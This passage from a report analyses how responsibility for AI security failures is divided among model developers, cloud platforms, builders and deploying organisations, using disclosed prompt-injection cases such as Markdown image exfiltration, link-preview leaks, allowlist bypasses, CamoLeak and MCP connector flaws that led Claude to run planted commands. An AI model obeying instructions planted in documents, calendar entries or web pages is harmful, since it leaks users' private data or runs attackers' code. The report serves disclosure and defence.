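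Microsoft says the application's safety system should inspect the content going into the prompt and exchanges with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications, but it does not mention how the answer is displayed. At the platform layer, Microsoft calls for a filter on outputs, but the filter is for harmful content such as hate, so a polite summary containing an image would pass. A builder could therefore follow Microsoft's description faithfully and never think about the renderer.

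Microsoft's guidance on planted instructions is also easy to misread. The AI page places protection against malicious inputs at the platform layer, where Microsoft has its own safety systems. The general cloud page assigns "mitigating prompt injection risks" to customers. The two are compatible if Microsoft filters what it can and the customer limits the damage from what gets through, but neither page describes that division.

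Product names can also mislead. In 2023, Microsoft fixed an image leak in its page for trying out models. The page was an application that Microsoft had built, so assigning the duty to whoever performed the task puts it on Microsoft. But the people affected were customers of a platform, and a table that lists duties under "platform customer" might put it on them.

### Amazon's and Google's equivalents

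An industry coalition found in May 2026 that Amazon had no AI version of its shared-responsibility model. *Prompt injection security*, a page in AWS's Bedrock documentation, is the closest equivalent. It applies the ordinary cloud division of responsibility and concludes that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares the problem to SQL injection, an older database flaw that Amazon's database customers also have to prevent themselves.

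David C warned against that comparison. Programmers can fully prevent the database flaw but not prompt injection, so AWS has assigned a duty nobody can fully carry out. AWS offers tools to help, but customers have to attach or enable them, and judging by the history of the metadata service, many will not.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* has a better version of the duty, because a customer can carry it out and an investigator can later check whether it did. Like David C, it advises organisations to rely on ordinary software outside the model to limit which tools the model can use and what data it can reach.

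Amazon says little about which company is responsible for what in its other guidance on AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems into four levels of independence, from an assistant that only reads a calendar to one that books meetings unprompted. It lists the controls each level needs but does not divide them between companies. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* does divide responsibility, using the same distinction between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud.

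Google Cloud makes customers of its AI platform responsible for monitoring their applications for security incidents and reporting them to Google where necessary. Because an image leak may not appear in the customer's records, the customer would be responsible for reporting an incident it had little chance of noticing.

A provider can also create new duties for its customers by changing its service, which can leave a gap in a previously complete division of duties even if the customer has changed nothing. AWS says Bedrock keeps customers' prompts from the companies that make the models, and considers this a key reason governments and businesses chose it. In 2026 it added an option under which Anthropic receives a customer's prompts and answers for certain models and keeps them for 30 days. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* accepts that the setting is the customer's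 responsibility under the usual model. But it objects that AWS gave no warning, so someone with the right access could change where a whole account's data went before the security team had heard of the option.

### CoSAI's five layers

The most detailed attempt to divide duties for AI is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. Its contributors and reviewers include staff of Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Intel and Cisco. Because model developers and cloud companies took part, the framework is more likely to match how they work, but the companies with the most to lose from a strict division also helped to write it.

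CoSAI extends earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's, to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The additions cover industry-specific rules, such as those for banking or health care, and the making of the model itself. CoSAI then sorts the parties into roles, since one company may fill several. Its main rule is "exactly one accountable party per component".

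In SiliconANGLE's definitions, the responsible party performs a task, the accountable party must answer for the result, and the liable party bears the cost. CoSAI's tables use "responsible" and "accountable" in roughly this way, and also include the labels "support" and "not involved".

The "integration security" row is the closest to the subject of this report. The application builder is accountable and the deploying organisation is responsible. The cloud company and the maker of any agent platform give support, and the model developer is "not involved". In other rows, the model developer has a supporting role in plugins, data connections and the application's safety systems. CoSAI does not define integration security, but the natural reading is that it covers connecting a model to a display or a tool.

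This answer is clear and mostly good. The builder chooses the renderer, and the model developer may not know whether its text will end up on a web page, in a spreadsheet or in a log. But "not involved" is too strong a description of the model developer's part in these failures. OpenAI changed GPT-5's default output format because of how developers' applications display text, and model developers train their models to resist planted instructions. CoSAI covers that training elsewhere, by making the model developer accountable for the model's safety and security systems.

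### The two models applied to an image leak

For the image leak in the workplace assistant, Microsoft and CoSAI would divide the duties roughly as follows.

| Part of the leak | Microsoft's layer | CoSAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The document enters the prompt | Application | The builder in a finished product; "shared" on a rented platform |
| The model follows the instruction | Platform, with the customer mitigating the risk | The model developer |
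| The service running the model returns the answer | Platform | Whoever runs that service |
| The chat window loads the image | Application | The builder |
| The assistant could reach the private data | Application and usage | The deploying organisation chooses the data; the builder enforces the choice |

The two assign responsibility for the display in the same way as the tracing method. Both also assign some responsibility to the model developer, which is fair.

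OpenAI's log page is harder to place in CoSAI's table. The bank tool's maker had blocked the leaking answer, but a page that OpenAI had made for developers displayed it anyway. If someone fills in the table company by company, the bank tool's maker is the application builder and OpenAI is the model developer. The integration-security row then makes the bank tool's maker accountable and leaves OpenAI out, which is plainly wrong. If the log page is treated as a separate component, OpenAI is its builder, and the same row makes OpenAI accountable. CoSAI intends this second reading, since it says that roles vary from one solution to another, but a hurried reader of the table could easily miss it.

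CoSAI's grading of assistants by independence has a similar problem. The levels run from 0, where an assistant only provides information, to 5, where it makes decisions across several areas of a business without approval. At the two lowest levels, the user or the deploying organisation keeps primary accountability, which CoSAI justifies by saying that a person must start or approve every operation. A chat assistant that answers questions is at level 0, but the chat window loads the image in its answer without anyone's approval. Because the scale measures only what the model may do and leaves out what the renderer does by itself, it would suggest that the user is accountable even though the user had no decision to make.

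### Where CoSAI's rule is hard to apply

CoSAI illustrates its rule with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal information after a prompt injection attack, and it holds four parties accountable. The model developer answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud company answers for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application's builder for its safeguards and access controls. The deploying organisation answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

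The framework gives each of its four components one accountable party, and CoSAI says the point is to replace "whose fault is this?" with a question about which layer's controls failed. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it is not enough where two duties overlap. The builder must have access controls that keep the chatbot away from personal data, and the deploying organisation must define which data the chatbot can access. If the organisation connected the whole customer database and the builder's software allowed it, each can say the other failed in its duty. Splitting the system further would help only if the parties had also agreed who must refuse an unsafe connection.

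Checking outputs raises the same problem. CoSAI assigns "output filtering" to the application builder, but it also asks whoever runs the model for customers to "monitor and validate outputs to prevent unintended disclosures", which include image leaks. Another table makes the model developer accountable for filtering and moderating content and gives the builder only a supporting role.

The component argument is stronger here because the checks can do different jobs. A company that runs a model can look for personal information or known attack patterns in the text, but it usually cannot tell whether a given customer's software will display an image address as harmless text or load the image, while the builder of that software can. OWASP's rule that every receiver should check what it receives also supports having two checks. But CoSAI does not say what each check should cover, and until someone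 does, each party can cite a document that appears to assign the job to the other.

CoSAI's wording adds to the uncertainty. It assigns one accountable party per component in its summary and main text, but one per activity in the highlighted principle on the same page. Checking output is one activity that happens in several components, so the first rule permits more than one owner and the second does not. At the highest levels of independence, CoSAI openly drops the single owner and gives the builder and the agent-platform company "shared accountability" for an agent's behaviour. It also recommends contract clauses for the most independent agents, a reasonable admission that the table alone won't settle who is accountable.

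CoSAI's framework has a separate table for prompts. For each of the three cloud arrangements, it lists who is responsible for seven kinds of text that go into a model, including the user's question, the builder's standing instructions and retrieved documents. The framework has no comparable table for the model's output, and no row anywhere about display. Display could fall under "application design" or "integration security", but a builder would have to infer that. Rendering deserves its own row because a change at that step would most reliably have stopped the leaks described so far.

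Dividing a system into components therefore settles many questions of responsibility, provided that the list includes the connections between them. A model and a chat window can each meet their own requirements while a leak still happens in the handover. SiliconANGLE's analysts reach a similar conclusion about agents and propose naming an owner for every handoff before an agent goes into use. Their proposal is commentary, and they have no evidence yet that it works, but the Capital One case supports it. Assigning an owner to "requests from customers' software to the metadata service" would at least have forced Amazon and its customers to discuss the risk.

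CoSAI's framework does not assign liability, and it leaves penalties and remediation to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI is less careful about this limit in its chatbot example, where it promises to show "who owns remediation for each" layer. Of the five meanings of owning a failure, the framework therefore covers prevention best. It covers some detection and disclosure by asking model developers to publish vulnerabilities and platform companies to notify customers of incidents. For repair, it names a party but gives no one a way to make that party act.

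### Where the comparison with the cloud fails

The cloud comparison works best for the ordinary software around a model. The people who write the display code, set the permissions and store the data can each change what they control with a predictable result. Assigning those duties by layer is no harder than assigning responsibility for a firewall, and it may be easier than it was for Capital One, because builders can study a dozen earlier leaks before they start.

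The AI model fits this division less well. A storage permission either allows outside access or doesn't, and a cloud provider can promise that it will work the same way tomorrow. AWS acknowledges that models are probabilistic and that the usual software tests are therefore necessary but not sufficient. A model developer can promise only a success rate, as the figures for Claude and GPT models showed. Making the developer accountable for a model's susceptibility therefore guarantees less than making a cloud provider accountable for access controls.

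Updates weaken the division further. When a cloud provider changes its service, a customer's files normally stay as private as they were. AWS warns that updating a model can alter its behaviour, and advises organisations to retest after each update. A customer's product may therefore change even when the customer has changed nothing. If the model developer decides when to update and the builder has to retest, someone needs to notify the builder, and neither Microsoft's layers nor CoSAI's integration-security row covers that. CoSAI does expect model developers to document changes between versions, which partly fills the gap.

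Customers also cannot tell from inspecting a model how it will respond to an attack. CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data among the risks of buying a finished AI product. Cloud customers have never been able to inspect a data centre either, but they rely on auditors, who can establish that a control operated for a year. CoSAI asks cloud companies for an independent audit report, but asks model developers for documentation and the results of simulated attacks. These results give customers less assurance because they establish only how the model handled the attacks that someone thought to try.

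A less obvious difference is that text in one layer can change how another layer behaves. A sentence in a customer's file doesn't change how Amazon's storage service behaves, but it may change how a language model does. The planted document enters at the information layer, changes what happens at the model layer and causes harm at the application layer, all within one request. SiliconANGLE's analysts say that the cloud model maps a stack of technology, while accountability for AI has to follow a decision from the original request to its consequences. In their example, an agent with access to customer records and email sends the records to the wrong person, even though every layer worked and every permission was valid.

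### When developers leave security to the model or the user

Having no division of responsibility at all is a bigger problem than these weaknesses, and it seems to be common. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe authorised attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on two commercial agent products. They say the cloud industry has defined responsibilities, while AI developers often leave security to the model, through vague instructions in a prompt, or to users who cannot fully judge the risks.

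One of the products was an assistant that helped programmers deal with bug reports on GitHub. It started work when a programmer tagged a report, and its developers told the team that a user who did so was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But outsiders could write the reports, and GitHub's formatting let them include text that the assistant would read and the programmer would not see. The programmer could therefore consent without seeing everything the assistant would read. The user's agreement also means little in an image leak, where the renderer does more than the user expects.

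The other product let customers build and test their own agents. Its makers imposed few restrictions because they assumed customers would add suitable safeguards before using an agent for real work. Amazon's optional metadata service follows the same logic, but this product's customers probably know less about the risk.

Two unnamed products from 2025 are weak evidence for a claim about what developers "often" do. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, a widely copied open-source assistant, in February 2026. They found that its team took security seriously and kept adding defences, but its permissions had become so complicated that users might weaken them by mistake. This leaves users with the same burden as if the developers had neglected security.

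AWS also warns that if every action needs a person's consent, approval becomes a reflex and shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". It recommends reserving human approval for actions with serious consequences. CoSAI requires builders to ensure that the interface supports informed decisions, even when the user is accountable. Under that rule, the GitHub assistant's developers could not have relied on the tag, because their users could not make an informed decision from what was on the screen.

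Eykholt and colleagues doubt that telling developers to build securely will achieve much. They would rather give developers ready-made protection, such as a sealed environment, added with a simple request, for running an agent's code. Google's "shared fate" rests on the same idea. Amazon's experience suggests that whoever supplies the environment should go further and turn the protection on by default, leaving developers to remove it if they choose, because many of those who need it most won't ask for it.

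## Failures in Markdown display and link previews

Researchers have reported data leaks through displayed images in dozens of AI products since 2023. The flaw is nearly the same in each product, but companies have responded very differently. Some fixed their renderers within weeks, while others called the behaviour intended or left users to manage the risk.

Much of the record comes from Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, and from companies that sell security products. Their severity ratings deserve some caution, but they usually give exact dates and quote the replies they received.

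### The first reports, 2023 and 2024

Rehberger told Microsoft about the leak in Bing Chat, its search assistant, on 8 April 2023, and told OpenAI about the same leak in ChatGPT a day later. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in about two months. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the fix was at least partly a content security policy, a list that tells the browser where a page may load things from. The policy blocked outside images but still allowed four Microsoft addresses, which Bing Chat needed for pictures it had generated.

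OpenAI at first decided not to fix the flaw, and Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records the decision as "won't fix". The company had no bug bounty when Rehberger first wrote, so he argued for a fix by email and later with public demonstrations. In December 2023 the ChatGPT website began checking with an OpenAI server that each image address was safe before loading the image. Embrace The Red pointed out that the website's own code made this check, so OpenAI would have to add it separately to every other version of ChatGPT. The check also let through some images from Rehberger's server, enough to leak data a few characters at a time. Embrace The Red later reported that OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, more than two years after Rehberger's first email.

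Google responded faster for some products than for others. Its security team took 22 minutes to accept a report about Generative AI Studio, a page for trying out models in the Vertex AI cloud service. Google then stopped the page from displaying links and images, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. It also confirmed a leak in NotebookLM, its tool for asking questions about one's own documents, but had not fixed it after 132 days, when Rehberger published Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024). The company fixed the leak within a week of publication.

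In August 2024 Rehberger demonstrated the leak in Google AI Studio, another page for trying out models, using employee reviews, one of which contained planted text. Willison (2024) noted in *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo* that AI Studio was then the only place to try Google's newest model, so people were more likely to use it on real data. Google's Logan Kilpatrick replied "on it" on 7 August, and Embrace The Red later confirmed a fix.

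The flaw affected Copilot Chat, an assistant for code editors made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* concluded from the repaired version that Copilot Chat no longer displayed Markdown images. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, understood that the repair blocked images from untrusted domains. Either repair would have stopped the leak that Rehberger demonstrated.

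| Product | Report | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | Up to 68 days |
| ChatGPT website | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, partial | About eight months |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 days |
| Vertex AI | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | Up to 50 days |
| NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | Up to 137 days |
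| GitHub Copilot Chat in the editor | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | Up to 108 days |

These repair times probably depended less on how serious each leak was than on how easily the product could do without images. A page for testing models can do without them more easily than ChatGPT can. Rehberger rated the leaks in the Azure and Vertex pages as medium, because neither page could yet fetch outside material by itself. Both companies repaired them in about seven weeks, while the more serious leak in ChatGPT stayed open until December.

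In all these cases, the company that built the display made the repair. GitHub's assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but GitHub apparently stopped the leak by changing its own display code, without needing a different model. The right team inside each company also had to take responsibility. Google's 2023 repair to Vertex AI did not protect NotebookLM or AI Studio.

### Intended behaviour, or a flaw?

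The leak appeared again in Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that Google released in November 2025. Antigravity grew out of Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had told Windsurf about the image leak in May 2025 and found it again in Google's version, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* quotes another researcher who reported the same leak and said that Google had "flagged my report as intended behavior". Google soon listed data leaks among Antigravity's known issues, which made further reports ineligible for a reward, but it also said that it was working on fixes.

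These two answers make different people responsible. If Google intends the editor to load outside images, programmers have to keep their secrets away from it. If the loading is a known issue, Google has accepted that it must fix the problem but hasn't set a date. Windsurf wrote the original code, but that makes little difference because Google decides what it ships.

Google had not fully fixed the problem by June 2026. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) showed Antigravity's chat loading an external image whose address contained a secret key. They work with 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI products. Their test made the attack easier because the user told the agent to do whatever a web page said. This makes the test weaker evidence about the model, but it hardly matters for the renderer, which loaded the image regardless of how its address got into the chat.

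Antigravity asked for the user's approval first, but the request described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and included neither the command nor the destination. Google therefore could not fairly blame a user who agreed.

Google already had a defence in Gemini, its general assistant. The company's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published five months before Antigravity came out, explains that Gemini recognises outside images and does not display them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google has also fixed an image leak in Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's own files. Rehberger guessed that Antigravity's release had caught Google's security team off guard, which would explain the flaw in November but not the seven months that followed.

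The makers of CodeGPT, an AI extension for a popular code editor, did not reply when the security consultancy VerSprite wrote to them by email and on their Discord server on 21 August 2025. VerSprite then tested the version released on 27 August and found that it still leaked. VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* contrasts this with another extension whose developers had fixed a very similar flaw. Anyone who still uses CodeGPT should test a current version before opening unfamiliar files with it, since users have no better source of information without a reply from the makers.

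Microsoft gave opposite answers to two reports that arrived a day apart. The security company Checkmarx sent the first on 15 October 2025, after getting Copilot Chat to leak a secret key from a programmer's environment through an image. On 4 November Microsoft replied that the leak was not a vulnerability, because the attack required the user to take several non-default actions, did not work reliably and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumed that people review and trust the code they choose to run. It passed the report to its engineers to consider making the behaviour clearer to users, but did not promise a fix.

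Microsoft's points about reliability and user actions, if accurate, are fair reasons to give a report lower priority. The argument from trust is weaker. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* explains that the planted text could be in an online article that the agent consults. A programmer who has reviewed all of a project's code may not have vetted every article the agent might read.

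On 16 October, Rehberger sent the second report, about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs. He showed that opening a shared document and typing a greeting could be enough to leak the contents of an email. Microsoft confirmed the flaw in November, paid him in December and finished the repair on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report (*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on Embrace The Red, gives the full timeline). Microsoft therefore treats leaks through its renderers as vulnerabilities when the user has to do almost nothing, and its disagreement with Checkmarx was about how much the user had to do.

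xAI was less receptive. Rehberger spent several weeks in 2024 answering its questions about Grok, its assistant, and Willison reports that xAI then closed all of the issues as "Informational".

### Links that need a click

Software that blocks images can still leak data through links, but only if the user clicks them. Checkmarx reported such a leak in Gemini on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix. Google also said the risk was too low for its security team to track.

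Checkmarx accepted that answer but thought Google should warn users, since the decision leaves them to manage the risk. Google does remove links that its Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous, but this offers little protection against an attacker's new address, because the service can only flag known addresses.

A click on a link is weak evidence of consent when the link's visible text is misleading. In 2024 PromptArmor showed that planted text could make Slack's AI search present a link as a way to log in again, with a private key hidden in its URL. Slack replied that it intends members to be able to search all public channels in their workspace. This was true but did not address the link, and Willison inferred from the reply that Slack had not understood the problem.

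Google's position on links is more defensible than its first answer on Antigravity, because an assistant is much less useful without working links, while few programmers need their editor to load images from strangers' servers. A builder that allows links can still give users some help in judging them. ChatGPT, for example, displays the full address of an unverified link and warns that it may include information from the conversation.

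### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Who can apply it | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Load no outside images | The application builder, or the maker of its display library | It is simple and works whatever the model writes |
| Load images only from approved domains | Whoever controls the web page around the chat | Useful pictures survive, and outsiders can inspect the list |
| Fetch images through the builder's own server | A builder that runs such a server | The builder can inspect or refuse each request |
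| Check each address before loading it | A builder that knows which addresses are public, or where each one came from | It allows the widest choice of images |

A deploying organisation usually can't apply any of these unless the builder offers a setting. A model developer can apply them in its own products, but not in applications that others build on its model.

Blocking all outside images has the best record, provided the builder also blocks everything else a page fetches automatically. Microsoft 365 Copilot removed ordinary images from the web pages it previewed inside a chat but still loaded fonts, whose addresses can also carry data. An earlier leak in the same product, which the security firm Aim Labs called EchoLeak, got past a filter that recognised the usual Markdown notation for links and images but missed a rarer one. Builders should therefore block the request when the page tries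 to load something, because a filter on the model's text would have to cover every way of writing an address.

The rule also has to cover every place where the output appears. In May 2026 Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the message. As with OpenAI's log viewer, a second display undid the protection provided by the first.

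#### Approved domains

An approved list works well only if nobody outside the company can receive data through any address on it, which is harder to ensure than it looks. Willison has collected several failures. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers bought. Superhuman, an email service, had approved a Google domain that also hosts forms, and a form passes whatever it receives to the person who made it. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. Microsoft's list for 365 Copilot included a Teams address that forwarded requests elsewhere, which helped make EchoLeak possible. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June.

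Bing caused a similar problem. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how an approved Bing address could make Microsoft's servers fetch an outside image for analysis. The browser's rule had no effect on this second request because the browser did not make it.

It can also be unclear who owns the list. Rehberger found that the rules protecting Microsoft 365 Copilot differed between Word, Excel and SharePoint, because the page around the assistant set them. Some lists contained test sites, and a few entries appeared to belong to individual employees. Microsoft owned both the assistant and the pages in that case, but many companies sell chat windows that customers embed in their own websites. Embrace The Red argues that such a product needs an explicit agreement about who prevents data leaks. The seller is better placed to prevent leaks because it can block outside images in its own display code,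 while its customers may never learn that their website's settings were meant to protect the chat.

#### The builder's own server

GitHub's website fetches outside images through its own server, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. Copilot Chat therefore could not leak a secret by putting it in a new image address. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found a way around this. Each image address was signed and contained nothing private, but the order in which Copilot requested the images spelled out the stolen text. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* demonstrated this by extracting the description of an unpublished security flaw in a private project.

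GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat completely, and by 14 August it reported the problem fixed. Its image server was a sensible design for pages that people write, because nobody can rearrange the images on those pages to match each reader's secrets. But a model writes a new page for every reader, and planted text can influence how the images are arranged.

#### Checking each address

OpenAI's check against a record of public addresses has a similar limit, which the company acknowledges. An attacker can assign an ordinary public page to each character and leak data one character per request. This is slow, and requests may arrive out of order. Embrace The Red suggests slowing it further by refusing to open the same address repeatedly within a conversation, or by reusing a stored copy of the page. Rehberger still considers the check a significant improvement, and by March 2026 OpenAI was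 also applying it to searches in its Deep Research feature.

Few builders can copy this repair because it requires a large, independent record of the web. Rehberger names Google as another company that uses one, and thinks Microsoft should too, since it also runs a search engine.

Anthropic's approach is easier to imitate. Its tool for reading web pages lets Claude open only addresses that the user supplied or a search returned, not addresses Claude composed itself. Anthropic had also allowed links found on pages Claude had already opened, and in July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has removed the exception. The tool fetches pages, but a builder could apply the same rule to images without maintaining a record of the web.

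For most products, it is sensible to start by loading nothing from outside and then add only the images that users clearly miss. Each of the more permissive repairs has needed at least one correction after release, and the builder has to keep maintaining it. That effort may be worthwhile for a large general assistant, but probably not for a tool that explains code.

### Link previews and their three parties

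A leak through a link preview involves three parties: the model's developer, the builder of the agent that posts the link, and the messaging company that fetches the page. The builder's display rules don't prevent the leak, because the builder's renderer loads nothing.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, from February 2026, examined this problem in agents used through messaging services such as Slack and Telegram. The open-source assistant OpenClaw was vulnerable in its default Telegram setup, but turning off link previews in its existing settings stopped the leak. PromptArmor also ran a public page where people could test their own combinations of agent and messaging service. Because volunteers chose what to test, the results can be used to identify combinations that leak, but not to estimate how common such leaks are.

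PromptArmor says messaging companies should let developers control link previews, and agent developers should use that control or pass the choice on to the user. It would also like messaging companies to offer the setting for individual channels, so that an organisation could set aside channels where agents can post safely.

This division is mostly right because it follows what each company knows. The agent's developer knows that a model wrote the message and may have read private data. The messaging company sees only a message with a link. It can often tell that an automated account posted it, but many such accounts share news or calendar links, and their users like the previews. Switching previews off for all automated accounts would protect people from leaks, but harmless services would lose their previews too.

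But PromptArmor's proposal depends on developers using the control once they have it, and the Slack case shows they may not. Slack's option to turn off previews was public by August 2024, when Willison wrote about it. A few months later, Anthropic published a set of example connectors with MCP, and the one for Slack left previews on.

Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the connector, so it would receive no more security fixes. Rehberger could not tell whether his report had prompted this. When he published Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* with Anthropic's agreement, people were still downloading the connector more than 14,000 times a week. He described a small fix, but each user or distributor had to apply it to their own copy.

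Restricting the connector to one private Slack channel would not have stopped link previews from sending data outside the company, because Slack's server contacted the outside address wherever the message appeared. An administrator could reasonably have expected the restriction to keep the connector's posts inside the company, so a deploying organisation could have made the right decision about permissions and still lost data.

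Under PromptArmor's division of responsibility, Slack had done its part and Anthropic, which made the connector, had not. Anthropic would presumably reply that it published the connector as an example and that others chose to rely on it. This defence has some merit where companies built products on the code without reading it, but it is weaker for Anthropic's original choice, because the warning and the remedy were both public before the connector came out.

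The flaw's severity is less certain. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates it 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while Rehberger scored it 7.5. An agent that reads only trusted documents and has no access to secrets poses little risk of a leak, so an organisation should look at its own setup before relying on either number.

Besides offering a control, messaging companies could keep previews on for people but turn them off by default for newly registered automated accounts, and let developers turn them back on. Existing services would continue to work, and a developer who had never heard of the danger would be protected.

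### Faults without an attacker

Some display faults occur without planted text. On 3 June 2026 an Antigravity user found that the editor's Markdown preview kept showing the old version of a file after the agent had rewritten it. According to the user's report on Google's developer forum, *Markdown Preview fails to sync/update after agent file modification tool calls*, the editing tab showed the new text, and closing and reopening the preview did not help.

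This is one person's report, and it may describe an ordinary software bug rather than an interface failure. The consequences could still be similar, because someone who checks an agent's work in the formatted view would be approving text that the agent had already replaced. The agent did what the user asked and the file was correct, so a better model would not have helped. Only Google, which makes the editor, can repair the preview.

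Formatting can also hide text from people while the model still reads it. Legit Security found that Copilot Chat, like the GitHub assistant that IBM's team attacked, read comments that outsiders could hide from human readers, and that it acted on them. In the company's first test, a hidden comment only made Copilot add a cheerful word to its answer, but the person asking the question could not see where the word came from. The assistant and the reader are working from different versions of the same page, whether or not anyone exploits the difference.

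Repairs can also alter what the user sees. Embrace The Red found that Microsoft's fix for the Azure AI Playground apparently inserted a space into the notation for images so that the page would no longer recognise it. A developer who wanted the model to write working Markdown would presumably have had to remove the space. ChatGPT's first address check accepted one of Rehberger's test images and refused another that differed by a single letter, with no explanation. Gemini handles this better by replacing a link it removes from a summary with the words "suspicious link removed", so the reader knows that something is missing.

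The application builder should usually own such faults, because only it can compare the text the model returned with what appeared on the screen. Even at Dartmouth, where OpenAI's new default had removed the formatting, the people who ran the chat tool were the ones who could see the result and advise users. Builders can make these faults much easier to trace by letting users view the model's original text. Users can then tell whether the error is in the model's output or the display, and report it to a company able to fix it.

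## Failures in tool connectors

An image leak exposes only what the model has read. A tool connector can do more damage because it lets the model's output change files, send messages or start programs. Disputes over connectors are also harder to settle, because a chat window can usually stop loading strangers' images without inconveniencing its users much, but someone who installs a connector that runs programs presumably wants it to do so.

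### What a connector can do on a user's machine

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers. Users can add Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP connectors that install with one click from Anthropic's own marketplace. Browser extensions, which they resemble, run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. Koi Security's *PromptJacking* explains that Claude's extensions run without one, so they can read any file, run commands, use stored passwords and change system settings.

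Anthropic says this access depends on the user's own permissions. On an office computer, that may rule out changes only an administrator can make, but the access still covers every document the employee can open.

Most connectors need little of this power. A calendar connector reads and adds appointments, but anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text in the calendar, where Claude will read it. If Claude has no other connector, planted text might spoil a summary or move a meeting. A connector that runs programs can do almost anything, but if Claude reads nothing from outside, its instructions come only from the user. When both are installed, text planted by a stranger can lead Claude to run programs.

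Neither connector's maker can detect this risk by testing only its own product, and the user may install the connectors months apart. The host, here Claude Desktop, is the only component that interacts with both.

### A fault in Anthropic's own connectors

On 3 July 2025 Koi Security reported flaws in three connectors that Anthropic itself had written for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Users had downloaded them more than 350,000 times. Each connector inserted the text it received into a script without neutralising characters that the script could treat as commands. In Koi's example, a user asks Claude an everyday question, and Claude searches the web and reads a page containing planted text. Claude then asks the Chrome connector to open an address, and the connector runs part of that address as a command.

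Programmers have long known how to keep software from running commands hidden in its input. A correct connector would not have run a hidden command, whatever Claude sent it. These connectors failed to follow OWASP's advice to treat a model's output as untrusted.

Anthropic confirmed a score of 8.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the software industry's usual severity scale, where 9.0 and above counts as critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* gives the same score. Anthropic released the full fix on 28 August, 56 days after the report. Koi checked the fix in September and published in November.

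Ownership was clear because Anthropic had written and promoted the connectors and could correct all three. It could not call them mere examples, as it might have done with its Slack connector. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the project's reference connectors as educational and not ready for production, and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. That warning to builders is clear, but anyone who ships such a connector anyway is left to find and repair its flaws.

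### Two connectors that worked as designed

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026, describes a failure with no faulty line of code to correct. LayerX, which sells browser security, combined a Google Calendar connector with Desktop Commander, a connector from a different developer, which can run programs. LayerX created an appointment containing instructions to download and run code, and asked Claude, in vague terms, to check the calendar and take care of what it found. Claude followed the instructions in the appointment.

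LayerX reported that the flaw affected 50 extensions with more than 10,000 active users. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, himself gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. Under version 3.0, a flaw can score 10 only if the attack needs no action from the user. Whether this flaw meets that condition is debatable, since the demonstration began with a user's request. CVSS scores measure a flaw's severity and don't determine who should fix it.

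Anthropic declined to act because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", the set of dangers it designs the product to withstand. It described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose their connectors and grant them permissions. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the target must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts".

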